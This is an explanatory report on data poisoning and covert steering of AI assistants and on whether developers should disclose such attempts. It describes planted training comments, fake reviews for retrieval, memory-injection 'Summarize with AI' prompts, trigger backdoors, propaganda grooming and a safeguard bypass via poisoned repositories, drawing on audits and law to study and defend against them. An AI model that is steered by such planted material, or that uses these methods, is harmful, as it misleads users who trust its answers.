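# Should AI developers publicly disclose attempts to poison or steer their models?

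## What poisoning and steering are, and who could be told about them

Data poisoning is the deliberate planting of material in training data so that a model learns behaviour the planter wants. It is the best-known form of output steering, which means covertly influencing a model's answers from outside, through its training data, the pages it finds when searching or its stored memory. The models discussed here are large language models, which run assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. State-linked propagandists have tried to steer them, and so have ordinary companies promoting their products.

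*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) points out that poisoning, unlike an influence campaign on social media, can affect users who never see the planted material. They see only its effect, in an answer from a system they already trust, so they have little reason to suspect anything unless someone better placed to notice the poisoning tells them. That is usually the developer, meaning the organisation that trains a model or runs the assistant built on it.

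### Where an answer comes from, and where an outsider can interfere

An assistant's answer can draw on four things: the text the model trained on, the later tuning that turned it into an assistant, web pages it looks up while answering, and notes it keeps about the user. An outsider can influence each of them. Suppose a company called Halvern sells kitchen water filters that don't remove lead and wants assistants to tell people that they do.

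Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text by adjusting its internal parameters. Developers scrape much of this text from the open web, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that the scale and variety of the sources give attackers many places to target. Halvern could pay someone to post comments praising its filters under thousands of articles about plumbing.

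Most of those comments would go nowhere. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds by splitting the journey into stages. The page has to accept comments, the software that turns web pages into plain text has to keep them, and the developer's quality filters have to let the page through. The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many training sets draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped planted text into saved copies of such pages, so as not to spam real sites. About 71.9% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived filtering. Multiplied together:

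0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

That is roughly one success per 750 pages tried, but even small amounts of training data can matter. Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training set whose filters the team used, and *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour, activated by a trigger, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The team's stage-by-stage analysis also ruled out online adverts as a route, because their content does not appear in the plain text that crawlers keep.

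Text that gets into the training set may not change a model's answers, because the next stage, tuning, seems to remove much of its effect. In tuning, the developer trains the model further on much smaller sets of example questions and answers, and on human judgements of which answers are better. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on text that favoured one brand over a rival (Citroën over Renault, for instance) and then tuned them on clean data. At the highest dose, one token in a thousand (a token is a word or part of one), their largest model favoured the planted brand 71.5% of the time before tuning, against 52.5% for an otherwise identical unpoisoned model. After tuning, the gap fell to 2.6 percentage points. Smaller models kept more of the effect, but the largest had only 1.3 billion parameters, so this trend is only a hint about commercial models.

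Attackers can also target tuning data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) notes that anyone who can put text on the web can attempt to poison pretraining, while poisoning a later stage takes access to some part of the developer's pipeline. That access may not be hard to get. Organisations often collect instruction data from crowdworkers and open-source contributors, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how attackers can mix in malicious samples because this data is hard to vet. Halvern, for example, could contribute a few hundred helpful-looking questions and answers about household water to a public dataset.

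An assistant with live search turns the user's question into search queries, fetches some pages, and gives their text to the model along with the question. Retrieval manipulation is steering through those pages or documents, and it requires no training run. For example, Halvern publishes a dozen "independent laboratory tests" of its filter for the assistant to find when someone asks about it. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain recounts trying a harmless version. He published a false claim about his own prowess at eating hot dogs, and chatbots repeated it. According to *GEOHunter* (2026), which maps one commercial network of this kind, operators without their own websites can publish through content platforms that AI search already treats as reliable, and can shape answers even when almost nobody reads the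 accounts directly. A page can contain commands as well as false claims, because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. NIST compares this weakness to the one behind decades-old database attacks.

Some operators target both the data language models are trained on and the pages they retrieve through search. Researchers call it LLM grooming when operators mass-publish propaganda online in the hope that language models will absorb or cite it. The usual example is the Russian-linked Pravda network.

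The last way in is through memory, which many assistants now use to save facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. Memory poisoning means planting instructions or false facts there. Microsoft (2026) found companies doing this with "Summarize with AI" buttons. Halvern would add such a button to its blog. Clicking it would open the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the article and remember Halvern as a trusted source on drinking water. If the reader asks weeks later which filter to buy for a house with lead pipes, the assistant may favour Halvern.

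Microsoft examined 60 days of links from email traffic and counted 50 distinct prompts of this sort from 31 companies, all of them real businesses. A planted memory can last a long time, depending on the system. In one trace in *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test suite for such attacks, an instruction planted in the first session was still among the memories supplied to the assistant before the twentieth session. In another trace, on a different memory system, the poisoned entry did not match the assistant's memory search but was retrieved because a harmless fact that did match was linked to it.

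### What steering is not

Misuse is the easiest of the neighbouring problems to distinguish from steering, because the user knowingly attacks the model by talking it into giving forbidden help, whereas steering deceives the user. Data poisoning can also enable misuse. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 trained on, after which users could get round the model's safeguards.

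Adversarial distillation is the unauthorised mass collection of a model's outputs to train a rival model. It copies the model without altering it. Developers also distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones, and *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes that authorised practice from the adversarial kind. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. This did not change the answers anyone else received, so there were no steered users to warn. A disclosure policy written for distillation would therefore leave out the people a steering campaign affects most.

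Search optimisation is harder to separate from poisoning and steering. Businesses have long arranged their pages to rank well in search, and generative engine optimisation aims to do the same for AI answers. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) traces it to work on rewriting pages to make them more visible in those answers. Google treats optimisation as spam when it is deceptive or manipulative. Its spam policies prohibit, among other things, hidden text, pages that look different to a crawler than to a person, and masses of pages generated to game rankings. They now also name attempts to manipulate "generative AI responses" in its search engine. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates that wording to May 2026 and notes that it extends existing rules without adding new ones.

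By that standard an accurate Halvern product page is optimisation, however cleverly written, and the fake laboratory reports are steering. A "ten best water filters" list on Halvern's own blog, with Halvern at the top, falls somewhere between. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT, asked for the best product of some kind, cited a company's self-flattering list in about 44% of cases. Readers of the blog can see whose list it is, but readers of the assistant's answer may not, since the assistant only sometimes shows the link. The definition of steering covers only what is done "covertly", and a developer that ignored that condition would end up reporting a lot of ordinary marketing.

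### Who can see an attempt

| Where the material sits | The developer can see | Outside researchers can see | Users can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Crawl records and the filtered training set | The web pages, public archives such as Common Crawl, the model's answers | The answer |
| Tuning data | The datasets and where they came from | Any dataset that is public, the model's answers | The answer |
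| Live search | Search queries, pages fetched, pages given to the model | The web pages, the answers, whatever log the provider releases | The answer and any links in it |
| Memory | Stored entries and when the assistant saved them | Planted links on public pages, memories in their own test accounts | The answer, and saved entries if they look in the settings |

The developer's column shows what a developer can access, but a developer may hold all the evidence of poisoning without knowing it. NIST concedes that finding a few planted documents in a web-scale training set may be very difficult, and Banerjee and Aarne add that poisoning leaves no obvious traces in the finished model.

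Outsiders usually have to study substitutes for the data and filters that commercial developers use. Graf and colleagues used Common Crawl in place of the big laboratories' private crawls, and tested one openly published set of filters because they could not test the commercial ones. When a model's training data is open, anyone can search it for Halvern's comments, though this also lets whoever wrote the comments check whether they were included.

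When a model searches the web live, outsiders see roughly what the provider chooses to release. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from search-enabled models, collected in March and April 2025. Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to cite nearly everything it read, but 7% of its citations pointed to pages missing from its own logs, and the team suspected that OpenAI trimmed the logs before releasing them. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date, but outsiders probably still depend on the provider's logs. *What Drives AI Citations?* observed much more than the answers alone reveal by replaying questions through the providers' programming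 interfaces, which showed the searches, the ranked pages and the selection among them. Even a full list of cited pages does not identify who wrote them or whether they belong to one operation. *GEOHunter* criticizes earlier audits for this and instead works from a known operation to the answers.

The developer of the affected assistant is also not always the first to know. Microsoft found the memory prompts through its email security business, and many targeted assistants that other companies run. A link in an email is evidence of an attempt, but only the assistant's developer and the user could check whether ChatGPT or Claude then saved the instruction. Microsoft doubts that users would know how to check, although its own Copilot has a settings page where people can view and delete saved memories.

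### Who could be told

A campaign is a set of attempts that share an operator, a tool or a purpose. A developer that found Halvern's campaign could tell any of the following.

- Affected users, who could delete the planted memory or think again about the filter. The developer can identify people with a Halvern entry in their saved memories. If the material reached the training data, the affected group might be everyone who ever asked about water filters.
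- Hosts of the contaminated data: the sites with the comments, the platforms carrying the fake tests, the maintainers of the public dataset. They can take the material down, and a site can start requiring people to log in before they post.
- Other developers, whose crawlers collect the same pages. What they need is mostly indicators, meaning technical traces, such as a domain or text pattern, by which others can recognise a campaign.
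- Government. For Halvern that probably means a consumer protection agency; for a foreign propaganda network, a security service.
- Vetted researchers, who could examine logs or samples under conditions of confidentiality and say whether the developer's account holds up.
- The public, which includes journalists, Halvern's competitors and Halvern.

"Disclose" can mean telling any one of these groups, and they need different information, so the practical question is what to tell each one and when. When Anthropic reported the distillation campaigns, it gave technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and published a general account with names and numbers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar division among three arrangements. Information sharing is a continuing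 and mostly voluntary exchange among developers, researchers and governments; incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event; and incident response is containing the damage, with the affected parties involved where necessary. The Forum lists data poisoning among the things its members may share with one another. None of the three arrangements has the general public as its main recipient, so a developer could take part in all of them without publishing anything.

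People who have thought about this lean towards one of three defaults. The first is to publish unless there is a good reason not to. Strauss and colleagues come close to this when they ask for full disclosure of search traces and citation logs, though their concern is credit for publishers, not attacks. The second is to share privately with those who can act. Frontier Model Forum members have an agreement to do this, and Banerjee and Aarne propose an AI version of the ISACs (Information Sharing and Analysis Centers), the membership bodies through which other industries exchange threat information. The third and most restrictive is to report only confirmed harm. The Frontier Model Forum leans this way on formal reports to government, which it wants tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, with near-misses left to voluntary channels. A developer following the first default would publish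 Halvern's name and methods on its website. One that shared privately would send Halvern's domains to a few security teams, and one that waited for confirmed harm would report nothing until it could identify a household that had bought the filter on the assistant's advice and kept drinking water with lead in it.

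## Deciding whether an attempt is real and worth reporting

When a developer finds Halvern's comments under an article about plumbing, it knows only that somebody posted them. The comments may never have reached a training set, or they may have reached one without affecting the model. An evidence ladder sorts such findings into four levels, each of which needs its own kind of proof: someone attempted to steer the model, the model took in the material, its answers changed, and people were harmed.

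### What each level takes to prove

To prove an attempt, a developer needs the planted material and a reason to think that somebody planted it on purpose. Logs can often supply both. A log of links might contain a prompt telling assistants to remember Halvern, and a site's account records might show forty new users posting the same sentence about water filters. Occasionally the plan itself leaks. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation of 73 documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. The agency planned a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks to influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 web pages for Germany. At least three of the Wikipedia-style sites went up before a hosting company blocked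 them. Few developers will have better evidence of intent than these documents, but they don't show whether a chatbot used any of the pages.

To prove that a model took in the material, the developer has to find it in its own systems. For live search and memory, the developer can look up which pages the assistant fetched or which entries it saved. Checking training data requires searching the corpus, the body of text the model trains on. The simplest method is to match web addresses. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) compiled 1,183 addresses of state media outlets and found 118 million articles from them in FineWeb, a family of open training corpora. Anyone making such a count has to decide whether to include duplicates. FineWeb keeps copies of the same page from different crawls, and removing them reduces the total to 58 million.

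Address matching also misses text that other sites have copied. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, looked for shared runs of five words instead. They found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in the open corpus CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. The team could not search commercial developers' corpora, as the developers themselves could have, so it gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from that news. The models supplied the expected second half 3–10% of the time, at least as often as they did for ordinary web text, which suggests that they had trained on the phrases.

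A developer can also find suspect material before it enters the training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which documents the training of a multilingual model, describes blocking web domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's. A developer that logs what such a filter removes can report an attempt and add that the filter kept out the material from those domains.

According to one survey, 26% of organisations have suffered data poisoning. One reason to distrust this figure is that it is hard to prove a model was trained on poisoned data. An organisation that rents its model from a developer has neither the training corpus nor the filter records, so it has little basis for an answer. Even developers may struggle to find a few planted documents, as NIST concedes. Respondents could have counted a blocked attempt, a strange answer or a mere suspicion, and the figure does not separate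 these from confirmed poisoning. It could also be too low, since an organisation that never noticed a poisoning would have answered no.

Proving that planted material changed a model's answers requires comparing its answers with and without that material. 404 Media describes researchers who did this with Reddit comments. They refused on ethical grounds to put their planted text on the live web. They added a sentence promoting a Mexican restaurant near Austin to the end of a comment, then asked a model for the best Mexican food in the area. The model recommended the restaurant and linked to the Reddit post.

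The comparison takes almost no work if the planted claim is unique. Nobody had praised Thomas Germain's hot dog eating before he made up a claim about it, so a chatbot that repeated the claim must have got it from him, directly or indirectly. The chatbots repeated it within 24 hours, which suggests they found it through live search, and the developers would have found it in their search logs. The security writer Bruce Schneier, however, presents the stunt as an attack on training data in *Poisoning AI Training Data*.

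Halvern's claims would be harder to test, because plenty of honest pages also recommend water filters and the same assistant can answer the same question differently. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index asked the model Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. The model sometimes presented the capture as fact, sometimes attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry, with or without a warning, and sometimes reported finding no evidence for it. One answer with the suspect page and one without would therefore prove very little, so the developer has to run each version many times and compare the rates.

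With pretraining, the comparison requires training a model twice. Waight and colleagues took an open model, Llama-2-13b, and gave it additional pretraining on Chinese state-coordinated news. After as few as 6,400 documents, it gave a more pro-government answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. This is good evidence of what such text can do to a model of that size. For commercial models, the team could only compare answers in Chinese and English, which is a weaker test because the two languages differ in much besides state news. Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of pairs. A commercial developer could run the stronger test on a small model of its own, though later tuning may remove most of the effect, as Graf and colleagues found with planted brands.

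Harm is the hardest level for a developer to prove, because the developer's records usually end with the model's answer. In the Halvern case, someone would have to link an answer to a purchase, and that purchase to lead in a family's water.

### Microsoft's memory prompts

Microsoft's findings on "Summarize with AI" buttons, published in February 2026, are strong evidence of attempts and almost no evidence of anything beyond that. The 50 prompts it counted came from companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Intent is hardly in doubt, because every prompt contained an instruction such as "remember" or "in future conversations". The researchers also traced the practice to ready-made tools, including the software package CiteMET, that their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

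The effects of a click are much less clear. Microsoft reports that they varied by assistant and over time, as memory features and defences changed, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. It doesn't say how many people clicked, how many assistants saved an entry, or how many answers changed. The report's most alarming story, in which a finance chief commits millions to a cloud provider because of a poisoned recommendation, is hypothetical, as are its scenarios about a failed business and an unsafe children's game.

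Microsoft could have investigated further for its own assistant, Copilot. One of the search queries it published identifies users who clicked on such links, and Copilot stores its memories as readable entries. With the users' permission, the company could have sampled those clicks and checked how many had created a memory entry. It could also have planted the same entries in test accounts and compared Copilot's recommendations with and without them.

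Even counting attempts takes some judgement. Microsoft's query for email traffic finds links that open an AI assistant with a prompt containing any of seven words, including "remember", "cite" and "future". It would also match a harmless button that asked an assistant to summarise an article about the future of farming, so somebody has to read the results.

Microsoft published these queries, the tool's name and the wording of several prompts. A security team can therefore search its own traffic, although a company could reword its prompts to avoid the queries. Microsoft withheld the names of the 31 companies, replacing them with labels such as "[health service]". A person who clicked a button on a health blog cannot learn from the report whether that blog was one of the 31, and has to check the assistant's saved memories instead. Microsoft does not explain why it withheld the names. Doing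 so is easier to defend when the effect of the attempts is unknown than it would be if the company had found that thousands of people had received altered health advice.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, a company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The sites seem to have few readers, and one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. A publisher that produces so much text for so few readers may well be writing for machines, though a contractor paid by the article might produce the same pattern.

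NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) assembles this evidence and adds a test of chatbots' answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, took 15 false claims that the network had spread and put each one to ten chatbots in three ways. One prompt was an innocent question, one assumed that the claim was true, and one came from a pretend bad actor seeking misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, gave no real response in 18.22% and debunked the claim in 48.22%. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles containing the false claims. NewsGuard withheld the results for individual chatbots because it considered the problem systemic.

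Seven months later a second audit reported a much lower figure. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025, in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok on 22 April 2025. The team entered 13 prompts into four instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Four used a Pravda link to support the false claim. The team attributed the Pravda citations to data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable material that poor sources fill the answer.

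### Why the figures differ so much

Much of the gap probably comes from the prompts. A third of NewsGuard's prompts came from the pretend bad actor, and some of these included instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. Someone who does that is misusing the chatbot, and NewsGuard's overall percentages do not separate misuse from steering. Of the 450 answers, 151 contained misinformation and 150 were replies to the bad actor, but the totals do not show how many were both. NewsGuard describes two examples in detail, about Truth Social and a burning effigy of Donald Trump. Both are questions an ordinary person might ask, and ten answers to them in total repeated the claim. From these figures alone, the misinformation rate for ordinary questions could be anywhere from about 3% (10 of 300) to 50% (151 of 300).

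Alyukov and colleagues instead chose a mix of prompts that lowered the overall citation rate. Three of their 13 prompts concerned broad claims that well-known news outlets had already debunked, and none of the 96 answers to those cited Pravda. The other ten were narrower. The team borrowed five from NewsGuard and modelled five on obscure Pravda stories, and 34 of the 320 answers to these ten prompts (10.6%) cited Pravda. NewsGuard's figure was 56 of 450 (12.4%). The two audits therefore found similar citation rates for narrow questions, although they tested different sets of chatbots and almost all the citations in Alyukov's later audit came from Copilot.

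The audits also scored answers differently. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a caveat urging caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted answers that confirmed the claim. An answer that presents a Pravda story as one side of "conflicting reports" could count as misinformation under NewsGuard's rule but not theirs. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard did not release its full set of prompts or a coding scheme, so outsiders cannot rescore its answers. NewsGuard also has some interest in reporting a high number, since it later promoted technical remedies in *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025).

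According to the second audit, successful grooming would make Pravda links appear on all sorts of questions, but they appeared only in data voids, where better sources were missing. This is decent evidence against propaganda having contaminated the models generally. It is weaker evidence against steering, because anyone who invents an event also creates a data void. For example, GDI says mainstream outlets had no reports of Russia capturing the village of Volnoye because Russia had not captured it, which left the subject to sites that said it had. Alyukov and colleagues accept that an operator could target such gaps, but they doubt that Pravda does, since it translates pro-Kremlin material wholesale, whether or not Western media cover the same subject.

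A developer can tell whether the Pravda pages affected an answer by removing them and checking whether the answer changes, even without knowing what allowed them in. The data void matters more when the developer chooses a remedy, because if it blocks one network, another can still fill the void.

### What later audits found

GDI built its questions entirely from known data voids, so its rates were higher. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. When they did so, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim 60% of the time and Mistral 20%. These figures are useful for comparing the two models, but they don't show how often ordinary users get such answers, because the questions were deliberately difficult.

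Other audits fall in between. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages and found that almost one-fifth of answers cited Russian state-attributed sources. Questions biased towards Russia produced more of these citations. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% refuted them. The Institute of the Estonian Language deliberately uses neutral, biased and manipulative phrasings in its benchmark of 75 questions, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models*.

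The largest audit found few citations of the Pravda network. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), a study for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of answers in Russian, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for 1% of these citations, and most of the rest went to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise before the vote, so the researchers mainly blame the way assistants choose sources in Russian and see little sign of coordinated interference. Data voids do not explain the result, since the hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics.

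The difference between Pravda and openly Russian sources matters for disclosure. The news agency TASS publishes under its own name. An assistant that cites it has made a questionable choice of source, especially if it doesn't say who owns TASS, but nobody has covertly influenced the assistant. If a developer reported every TASS citation as steering, the Pravda cases would be hard to find among citations that resulted from the developer's own search settings.

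GDI also ran a small test for an effect, asking Claude the same questions with and without a list of 191 sites to exclude. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers agreeing with the claim changed little, from 10 of 34 in one condition to 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that the sites made no difference, but the result shows why evidence that a model took in material is not enough to establish that the material changed its answers. The answers may have changed little because other pages carried the same claims. NewsGuard had warned that blocking the Pravda network would not remove falsehoods that it copies from elsewhere.

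### Records that would settle the question

No audit so far can tell how many people have received a steered answer about Ukraine, because none of them knows what people ask. That number depends on three rates multiplied together:

share of answers steered = (share of questions on which Pravda pages compete) × (share of those for which the assistant uses a page) × (share of those answers that change as a result)

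Audits estimate the second and, roughly, the third, on questions the auditors chose. The first is in the developer's logs. Suppose one question in 10,000 is of the narrow kind that turns up Pravda pages, and 1% of the answers to those questions use a Pravda link to support a falsehood, the rate Alyukov and colleagues found on their own prompts. One answer in a million would then be affected. That is negligible for most users, but an assistant that answers 100 million questions a day would still give 100 false answers daily, perhaps concentrated among people who read about the war in Russian.

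A developer could replace these guesses with a few records. From its search logs, it could count how often the assistant fetched pages from known Pravda domains, by language and month, and how often it passed their text to the model. It could rerun a sample of the questions that led to those fetches, several times each, with the pages removed. For training data, it could count Pravda pages before and after filtering, and search for the same sentences on other sites, since the network copies its material and keeps adding domains. If it blocked the domains at some point and the model did not change at the same time, it could roughly compare answers from before and after the block. None of this requires publishing anyone's conversation. Alyukov and colleagues ask for aggregated data on how people use chatbots, which is close to the first of these records.

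### Protest and pranks

Some people plant false material without a product or government to promote. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, offers website owners links to a nearly endless supply of computer code containing logic errors, which the owners hide in their pages for web crawlers to follow. Futurism quotes the project as saying it wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" and reports an insider's claim that the members work for major US AI companies. It was unclear at the time how many sites would take part and how easily developers could filter out the code.

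This is data poisoning by the definition used here, because the organisers want models to learn to write faulty code. Their political motive makes no difference to a programmer who receives that code. The project's announcement makes the attempt unusually easy to prove. Showing that the distributed code entered a developer's corpus would require searching the corpus for it. Even then, an effect on finished models could be hard to find, because the web already contains a lot of faulty code.

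The Reddit group r/poisonAI got further by posting absurd claims in the hope that AI systems would repeat them. The group, which Gray (2026) calls r/poison in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems*, started in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August. One claim was that Donald Trump had died of rabies after JD Vance bit him. According to Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies*, an outlet called WKNA49 then reported the death as news. In June, users of the search engine DuckDuckGo saw an AI summary stating that Trump had died. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the summary cited the WKNA49 article and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" its feature, and it fixed the result.

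The public evidence of an effect is better for this prank than for any of Microsoft's 50 prompts, because the claim was unique and false and the answer cited its source. Leaving out pranks would therefore exclude one of the clearest cases on record, and it would require developers to judge motives they usually cannot see. Robbie Fordyce, a media researcher at Monash University, told Gray that the poison groups' tactics work much like those of brands that optimise for AI answers. A more practical test is who the material is written for. A satirical newspaper writes for people who get the joke, so a chatbot that repeats one of its stories has made its own mistake. Members of r/poisonAI, by contrast, openly write at least partly for crawlers.

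*DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, classifies the case as an incident because of "misinformation harm to the community". The entry, whose reasoning is labelled as AI-generated, identifies nobody who believed the story or acted on it. That would place a changed answer on the ladder's top level without the evidence that level needs. A developer that had to report "harm" would want to know whether the regulator counted a changed answer as harm or required evidence that someone had believed it or acted on it.

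### Where to set the threshold

A reporting rule could start at any of the lower three levels. The table shows what the public evidence on each case would trigger.

| Case | Report every attempt | Report confirmed intake | Report confirmed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's memory prompts | All 50 prompts, clicked or not | Only prompts that an assistant saved, a number nobody has published | Nothing yet |
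| Pravda network | Millions of articles, or one campaign | Yes, since chatbots have cited its pages | Individual answers that relied on its pages; the total is unknown |
| Poison Fountain | Yes, from the day of its announcement | Nothing until a developer finds the code in its corpus | Nothing yet |
| r/poisonAI | Every joke written for AI systems | The pages behind the rabies answer | The rabies answer |

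Reporting every attempt would cover all four, but it would also produce a great deal of noise. Reddit told Gray that its recent improvements had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments, and a developer's crawlers cover far more than Reddit. The 0.13% estimate for comments suggests that most planted material never gets into a model. Counting by campaign would make the volume manageable. Pravda would be one entry, with an estimate of its size, much as OpenAI's threat reports describe whole operations. It would still be hard to tell a campaign from ordinary marketing when the developer has only a self-flattering list on a company's blog.

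Confirmed intake is probably a sensible compromise for memory, because a planted entry that the assistant has saved can affect one identifiable person for months. It suits live search less well. An assistant that reads a Pravda page to debunk it has still taken the page in, and most of the Pravda citations that Alyukov and colleagues found were in answers that did not support the false claim. For training data, the threshold would catch almost any campaign large enough to leave a few pages in a corpus, whether or not those pages had any effect. It would also miss blocked attempts. A developer that blocked 10,000 of Halvern's comments would have nothing to report, even while a competitor with a weaker filter kept collecting them.

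Requiring a confirmed effect before an attempt must be reported would keep reports rare and serious, but it would also let developers avoid the duty to report by never investigating. Some effects, such as DuckDuckGo's rabies answer, would qualify at once. Usually, though, confirmation depends on a test that the developer chooses whether to run. That test is expensive for pretraining, and users are unlikely to notice anything that would prompt one in a campaign like Halvern's, which only nudges a recommendation.

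Confirmed intake has a milder form of the same weakness, so counting attempts by campaign is a better starting point, as long as each report states the highest level reached and what the developer did to check the levels above it. "Not tested" would then be recorded separately from "tested, no change found". Under this rule, Microsoft's report would have listed 50 prompts from 31 companies and marked both saved memories and changed answers as not measured. Readers could then have asked why Microsoft had not measured them at least for Copilot.

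## Checking which laws require a report

Once a developer knows how far Halvern's campaign got, it has to check whether any law requires it to report the campaign. As of December 2026, none of the EU and US laws covered here requires a developer to report a poisoning attempt just because it happened. Most require a report only after serious harm or a break-in, and Halvern doesn't need to break into anything to post comments that a crawler later collects.

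For comparison, suppose Halvern also pays a hacker, who steals an employee's password, logs in to the developer's systems and adds 300 flattering examples to its private tuning data. The model might learn the same thing from the hacked examples as from public ones, but the law often treats the two cases differently.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act names data poisoning in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble lists poisoning among the attacks that providers of these systems should take security measures against. Article 15 requires providers to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate training data. It doesn't require them to report these attempts, so a provider that found and deleted Halvern's examples without telling anyone would have complied.

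A general-purpose assistant is not normally a high-risk system, and these rules do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The new date for listed uses such as recruitment is 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. For AI built into regulated products, the date is August 2028.

The amendment did not roll back the separate rules already in force for the large models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to protect it against cyberattack and to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

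Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarises what makes an incident serious. It must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nearly all of these are harms, the highest level of the evidence ladder. Halvern's campaign could qualify if a family drank water with lead in it because an assistant had recommended the filter, since "indirectly" seems to cover a model that only gave the advice. But the developer would first have to learn that this had happened. False answers about the war in Ukraine fit less well. Only the third item could plausibly cover them, and it requires somebody to have infringed a legal obligation. It isn't obvious that a chatbot's false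 answer about a battle would meet that requirement.

The Act leaves "undue delay" undefined, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice fills the gap. The Commission published this voluntary code in July 2025, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it. Its deadlines start when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
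|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

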